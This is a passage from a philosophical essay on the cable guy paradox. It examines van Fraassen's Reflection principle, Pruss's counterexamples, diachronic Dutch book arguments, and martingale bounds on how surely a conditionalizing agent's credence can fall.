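The repair also restores the partition that van Fraassen's argument depends on. Without it, the customer's evidence at the halfway moment might be that the cable guy has not come by nine, or that he has not come by ten. Both can be true, so her possible bodies of evidence overlap, and her present credence need not be the average of the later ones.

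Whether the case refutes Reflection depends on what can replace *t*. If *t* must be a time on a clock that the customer can see, her credence of 1/2 satisfies Reflection exactly, so the case is not a counterexample. If any description of a moment can replace *t*, the halfway moment refutes the principle even for an ideal agent. This second reading is very generous, but neither the formula nor the usual restriction to people who conditionalize excludes it.

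### A clock time that the viewer cannot recognise

Pruss designed his film of the front door to defeat the demand for a particular time. The customer has no clock, but she knows beforehand that her credence in AFTERNOON will be above 1/2 at exactly 6 p.m., because the associate has timed the film that way.

Pruss does not yet count this as a counterexample, because he states Reflection for cases in which one is sure of having a specific credence, and the customer doesn't know how far above 1/2 hers will be. So he argues for a stronger principle, that anyone sure of having *at least* credence *r* at a specific time should have at least *r* now. He then supposes that there are infinitesimal probabilities, greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. If the associate always starts the film more than an infinitesimal time before six, the customer's credence at six will exceed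 1/2 by more than any infinitesimal α. She is therefore sure of having at least 1/2 + α, and by the stronger principle she should have at least that credence now, although the right credence is exactly 1/2.

The infinitesimals are unnecessary. Van Fraassen's conditional formula makes her present credence the average of the credences she may have at six. If all of those are above 1/2, so is their average. Pruss's own 2015 averaging version of Reflection leads to the same clash.

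A longer film makes the gap easier to see. Suppose the associate shows it the next day, starting at a time between 2 and 6 p.m. that the customer can't identify, chosen so that exactly half of the wait has played by 6 p.m. Her credence in AFTERNOON at 6 p.m. will then average ln 2, or about 0.69. This is the halfway moment again, now at a fixed clock time. The example doesn't need the continuous time that Pruss assumes, since a film of 480 stills, one for each minute, would give almost the same average.

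So the customer's ignorance of the time already explains the failure. IanS, a reader who commented on Pruss's post, tentatively suggested this. The only time she can recognise is the running time of the film, and there is no running time at which she is sure to favour the afternoon, because she may already have seen the cable guy arrive in the morning. If somebody told her when it was six, she would learn nothing from the cable guy's absence from the film so far, since the associate had arranged it. If the associate ran the film backwards, as the friend does in Restall's story, he could arrange for her to favour the morning at six instead.

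Pruss replied that it seems too much to require people to know exactly what time it is. That would be true of a general requirement, but IanS wanted it only where the exact time matters, and Schervish and colleagues' condition had already exempted cases where it doesn't. A person who expects to read tomorrow's forecast sometime after breakfast can defer to her later self without a watch, as long as learning the exact time would give her no information about the weather.

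Later reformulations of Reflection need a similar proviso. In 1978 Wolfgang Spohn proposed an "iteration principle" that is almost equivalent to van Fraassen's, and *Redundant Reflection* (2025), a paper in statistics, uses a principle with the same name as its standard of rational updating. Spohn (2023) now defends a broader "full reflection principle", on which one should defer to whichever of two epistemic states one takes to be superior, whether it comes earlier or later. People should thus defer to their later selves when they expect to learn something and to their earlier selves when they have forgotten something. This handles Rowbottom and Baumann's customer, who forgets overnight that the cable guy is coming in the morning. On the supposition that she was certain of it the day before, she should be certain of it again.

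Spohn holds that every change of opinion is either favourable or unfavourable, but the halfway self is harder to classify. She has learned something and lost nothing, which Spohn would ordinarily call a change for the better, yet it would be a mistake to defer to her. Spohn lets each person judge which of her states is superior, so the customer may refuse to give the halfway self that status. She can't refuse because of the amount of evidence, since the halfway self has more than she does. Her reason has to be that the halfway self will not know which moment it is.

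## Coherence over time: why certain regret yields no sure loss

A customer who conditionalizes and can see a clock satisfies Reflection. Van Fraassen first argued for the principle on the grounds that a bookie can guarantee himself a profit from anyone who violates it. The bookie uses a Dutch strategy, a plan for offering bets over time that the other person considers fair when each is offered but that together guarantee that person a loss. Regret seems to make such a plan possible, because people will pay to get out of a bet they regret. If the morning bettor's certain regret also meant a certain loss, she would have a reason to avoid the bet whether or not one accepts ACF.

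The Dutch book method is older than Reflection. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proved that someone whose credences break the rules of probability will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. David Lewis extended the proof to bets made at different times, as Michael Rescorla relates in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016). Lewis showed that in certain situations a bookie can exploit anyone who updates by a rule other than conditionalization.

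### A sure loss at the races

In van Fraassen's example from *Belief and the Will*, a racegoer has credence 0.4 that tomorrow he will think a horse has a 2/3 chance of losing. He has credence 0.3 that he will think this *and* the horse will lose. His credence now that the horse will lose, given that his credence tomorrow will be 2/3, is therefore 0.3/0.4, or 3/4. Reflection requires it to be 2/3. Today a bookie sells him three bets, each at a price he considers fair.

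| Bet | Pays | Condition | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | His credence tomorrow is 2/3 and the horse loses | $0.30 |
| 2 | $3/4 | His credence tomorrow is not 2/3 | 0.6 × $3/4 = $0.45 |
| 3 | $1/12 | His credence tomorrow is 2/3 | 0.4 × $1/12 = $1/30 |

The racegoer pays 3/4 + 1/30 of a dollar, or about 78 cents. If his credence tomorrow is not 2/3, the second bet pays him 3/4 of a dollar and the others pay nothing. If it is 2/3, the third bet pays him 1/12 of a dollar and the bookie buys back the first bet for 2/3 of a dollar, which the racegoer now thinks is a fair price, so he again receives 3/4 of a dollar in total. Either way, he has lost 1/30 of a dollar before the race starts.

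In Briggs's general formula, the guaranteed loss per dollar of the first bet is *d* times the difference between *n* and *r*, where *d* is the chance that the later credence will be *r* and *n* is the present credence on the supposition that it will be. Here the loss is 0.4 × 1/12. For someone who obeys Reflection, *n* equals *r*, so the loss is zero.

### What such a loss proves

David Christensen argued in 1991 that obeying Reflection would sometimes be foolish. He imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take it should not already be 99% confident that she can fly, even though a bookie could profit from her refusal. Christensen concluded that a sure loss over time is not a sign of irrationality. A bookie can also profit from two people who disagree, by selling a dollar bet to one for 60 cents and buying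 the same bet from the other for 40. Neither need be irrational, and he thought the same was true of one person whose opinions change from one day to the next.

Briggs thinks this goes too far. People have to reason and make plans over time, so a person's earlier and later opinions should fit together better than those of two strangers. Briggs therefore keeps Lewis's argument for conditionalization and rejects only van Fraassen's argument for Reflection, arguing that the racegoer's loss reveals self-doubt rather than incoherence. It is incoherent to believe both a proposition and its negation, but the belief that one has such a pair of beliefs, though it may be mistaken, is not a contradiction, since it could be true. Similarly, someone who violates Reflection suspects that she will fail to conditionalize, and she may have good reason for that suspicion.

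Briggs tells the two apart by asking whether the bets a person actually accepts would lose in every possible situation, including those in which her credences are different. Suppose the racegoer's credence tomorrow is not 2/3, so he sells nothing back. Had it been 2/3, and had the horse lost, the three bets he holds would have made him a profit of 30 cents, so he is not incoherent by this test. The bets against someone who fails to conditionalize do lose in every situation, because Briggs, following Lewis, assumes that she cannot be wrong about her evidence and leaves out situations in which it is false.

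Anna Mahtani objects to this test in *Diachronic Dutch Books*. Suppose the racegoer will know tomorrow what his credence is. Because that knowledge is part of his evidence, the test must exclude situations in which his credence is different, and the 30-cent profit disappears. He now counts as incoherent, although he has only gained some knowledge of his own mind. Briggs accepted this result in correspondence, holding that a coherent person has to know that she will conditionalize. Mahtani replies with the example of a chess spectator who quickly and correctly works out which player can force checkmate. The spectator is not quite sure that she reasoned properly, but it would be harsh to call her incoherent. Mahtani concludes that the Dutch book arguments for conditionalization and for Reflection either both succeed or both fail.

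Her objection seems decisive against the test, but the underlying distinction between suspecting a mistake and making one still holds. More recently, Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, examine which violations of Reflection a bookie can exploit. They describe someone who will become certain of heads if a fair coin lands heads but will stay at 1/2 if it lands tails. Her later credence in heads averages 3/4, so she violates Reflection. If she always knows her own credences, a bookie can exploit her in all three versions of the betting story they consider. If she doesn't, the result depends on the version and on how reliably she acts on her credences.

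The cable guy's customer would be in much the same position if she kept her credence in MORNING at 1/2 until he came. Before 8 a.m., a bookie could buy from her, for 3/7 of a dollar, a ticket that pays $1 if MORNING is true, with the sale cancelled if the cable guy arrives by nine. If he had not arrived by then, the bookie could sell the ticket back to her for half a dollar. The bookie would gain 1/14 of a dollar with chance 7/8, and a side bet on an arrival by nine would turn this into a certain gain of 1/16 of a dollar. She avoids this sure loss by lowering her credence to 3/7 as she waits, which is the same change that makes her regret the morning bet.

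### Selling the bettor a cancellation

Some foreseen regrets do cost money. Pruss (2023) gives an example in a post on the independence axiom, a principle about preferences between gambles. In a concrete version, a traveller prefers Rome to Oslo and Paris to Cork. She could choose a voucher for Rome if a coin lands heads and Paris if it lands tails, but she chooses one for Oslo on heads and Cork on tails. However the coin lands, she will then pay to switch vouchers. To profit, the seller only has to wait for the toss, which everyone can see.

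The friend who took the other side of the morning bet has no such moment to wait for. Suppose he plans to sell the customer a cancellation at 9 a.m. If the cable guy hasn't come, her bet is worth about −$1.43 and she will pay up to that much to be rid of it. If he has come, she has won, and the friend owes her $10. The friend's average gain is

7/8 × $1.43 − 1/8 × $10 = $1.25 − $1.25 = 0

Acting sooner does not help the friend. If he waits until a fraction *r* of the morning has gone, he has a 1 − *r*/2 chance of being able to charge her 10*r*/(2 − *r*) dollars to cancel the bet, and an *r*/2 chance of losing $10 before then. His expected gain and expected loss are both 5*r* dollars. If he charges only one cent, he can make the offer about 29 seconds after eight, when she would first accept it. On average, he would collect the cent on 1,000 days out of 1,001 and lose $10 on the other day,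 which is the total he collected on the rest.

To be certain of a profit, he would need a rule that always has him act after 8 a.m. but before the cable guy arrives. Another of Pruss's posts, *The light and clap game*, shows why no such rule exists. A light will come on at a random time after 10 a.m. and no later than 11. Alice wins if she claps exactly once after ten but before the light comes on. Whenever it comes on, she will have had time to clap first, but no strategy guarantees that she wins. To beat a light that comes on at 10:01, a guaranteed strategy must have her clap within the first minute. She can't tell such a light from a later one until the minute is over, so she must clap within the first minute whenever the light is due. The same argument applies to any shorter time, so she would have to clap by ten o'clock itself, which is too early.

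A friend who secretly knew when the cable guy was coming could sell the cancellation just in time. This would not count against the customer, because Zollman and Dorst, like most writers on the subject, require the bookie to have no evidence that the other person lacks. It also would not matter if a bookie could profit by making infinitely many bets with unlimited stakes, because he could use the same resources to beat someone who bets on a fair coin, by doubling his stake after each loss until he won.

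IanS, commenting on a post by Pruss about regret, noticed that the cable guy's customer is safe from a Dutch book. He thought this made her regret much easier to dismiss than regret that a bookie can exploit. That seems right. She is certain that she would pay something to cancel at some time, but there is no sum, however small, that she is certain she would ever pay.

### Looking at separate moments

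The regret is certain only because the customer watches continuously. *Predictability of future credence changes* (Pruss 2023) gives a short proof that updating at separate moments rules out such certainty.

1. Suppose she is sure that her credence will be below 1/2 after some update.
2. Then there is a first such update, and she will recognise it when it comes.
3. By the optional sampling theorem, the average of her possible credences at that update equals her credence now, which is 1/2.
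4. But every one of those credences is below 1/2, so their average is below 1/2 too, which contradicts the third step.

The theorem applies because credences cannot go below 0 or above 1. By contrast, a gambler with unlimited credit who bets a dollar on each toss of a fair coin has no limit on his winnings or losses along the way. He is certain to be a dollar down eventually, even though every bet is fair.

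If the customer looks at the door once a minute, for example, her credence in MORNING at 8:01 will be 239/479 with chance 479/480, or 1 with chance 1/480, which averages to exactly 1/2. If she looks every second, the chance of finding the cable guy there at the first look falls to 1 in 28,800, but it stays above zero for any finite number of looks per second.

The same proof applies to the difference in expected utility between two options with bounded payoffs. It shows that if someone who updates at separate moments is certain to prefer the second option at some point, the second option already has the higher expected utility. For such a person, ACF follows from the expected utility rule, so it can never break a tie, and two options can never both bring certain regret. This may be part of why ACF seems so plausible, since people mostly think of news as arriving in separate pieces.

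If the morning bettor watches continuously, the second step of the proof fails, because there is no first moment at which they regret the bet, just as there is no smallest number greater than zero.

### How far the credence can fall

The averaging argument does work for any particular credence below 1/2, because there is a first moment at which the customer's credence reaches it. Call that credence *c*, and let *q* be the chance that her credence ever gets that low. If it doesn't, the cable guy has come first and her credence has gone to 1. The average has to be 1/2, so

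*q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × 1 = 1/2, which gives *q* = 1/(2(1 − *c*))

Her credence falls to 0.4 if she is still waiting at 9:20, which has a chance of 5/6. The chance that it falls to 0.49 is about 0.98. The chance that it falls to *c* approaches 1 as *c* approaches 1/2, but reaches 1 only at *c* = 1/2, where her credence has not fallen at all.

There is a limit to how sure anyone who conditionalizes can be that her credence will fall. Suppose her present credence is *p*, and she stops when it first falls to *c* or lower, which has chance *q*. If it never does, it can end no higher than 1. So *p* is at most *qc* + (1 − *q*), and *q* is at most (1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*). This is a form of the maximal inequality for martingales, which Jean Ville and Joseph Doob developed in the first half of the twentieth century. The morning bettor's chances exactly equal this limit, so nobody who conditionalizes from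 a credence of 1/2 can be surer than she is that their credence will fall to 0.4, or to any other particular figure.

A formula in *Being Sure and Being Confident That You Won't Lose Confidence* (Pruss 2016) fits this limit. Pruss calculates that if being confident requires a credence of α, being confident of never losing that confidence requires a credence of 1 − (1 − α)². If α is 0.9, for example, the required credence is 0.99. By the inequality, the chance that a credence of 0.99 will ever fall to 0.9 is at most 0.01/0.1, or one in ten.

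### Regret whichever option one takes

In his post *Brownian motion and regret*, Pruss describes a game in which both accepting and refusing bring certain regret. Brownian motion is a random path that moves continuously and, from wherever it is, is as likely to end up higher as lower. The path starts at zero, and a player who accepts the game receives its value at time 1, or pays if the value is negative. The game is free and its expected value is zero, so a player may accept or refuse. But before time 1 the path is certain to fall below zero and rise above it infinitely often. A player who accepted will wish she had refused whenever the path is below zero, because the expected payoff is then negative, and a player who refused will wish she had accepted whenever it is above zero.

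ACF doesn't rule out either choice, because of its "unless both" clause. Kierland and colleagues doubted that the clause would ever be needed, but in Pruss's game each option is worse than the other at some point, so Hájek was right to include it. Again, a bookie cannot turn the regret into a sure profit. If the final payoff has a standard deviation of one dollar, the path has only about a 92% chance of ever falling ten cents below zero.

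The game also helps explain why only one of the cable guy bets brings certain regret. A credence that moves only continuously behaves like the Brownian path. If it is certain to fall below its starting value, it is also certain to rise above that value. The customer's credence in MORNING is certain to fall below 1/2 but not certain to rise above it, because the doorbell may make it jump from just under 1/2 to 1.

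Causal finitism is the view that nothing can have infinitely many causes in its history. Pruss points out that his game is impossible if this view is true. He thinks the view would probably rule out the cable guy case too, since a person who watches a door continuously bases her opinion on infinitely many observations. Pruss is not convinced that regret should always be avoidable, but anyone who is would then have some evidence for causal finitism.

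It would be weak evidence for causal finitism. Neither game costs the player anything on average, and it is hard to see why a harmless regret should be impossible. It seems better to treat continuous watching as an idealisation, like a frictionless surface in physics. If the customer instead checks once a second, the chance of regret falls from 1 to 28,799/28,800 and the value of both bets stays the same. Causal finitism would still stop the cable guy case from being a counterexample to ACF, because it would leave only people who update at separate moments, and for them the principle follows from expected utility. But then no possible customer could be certain of regretting the morning bet, so ACF would give her no reason to prefer the afternoon.
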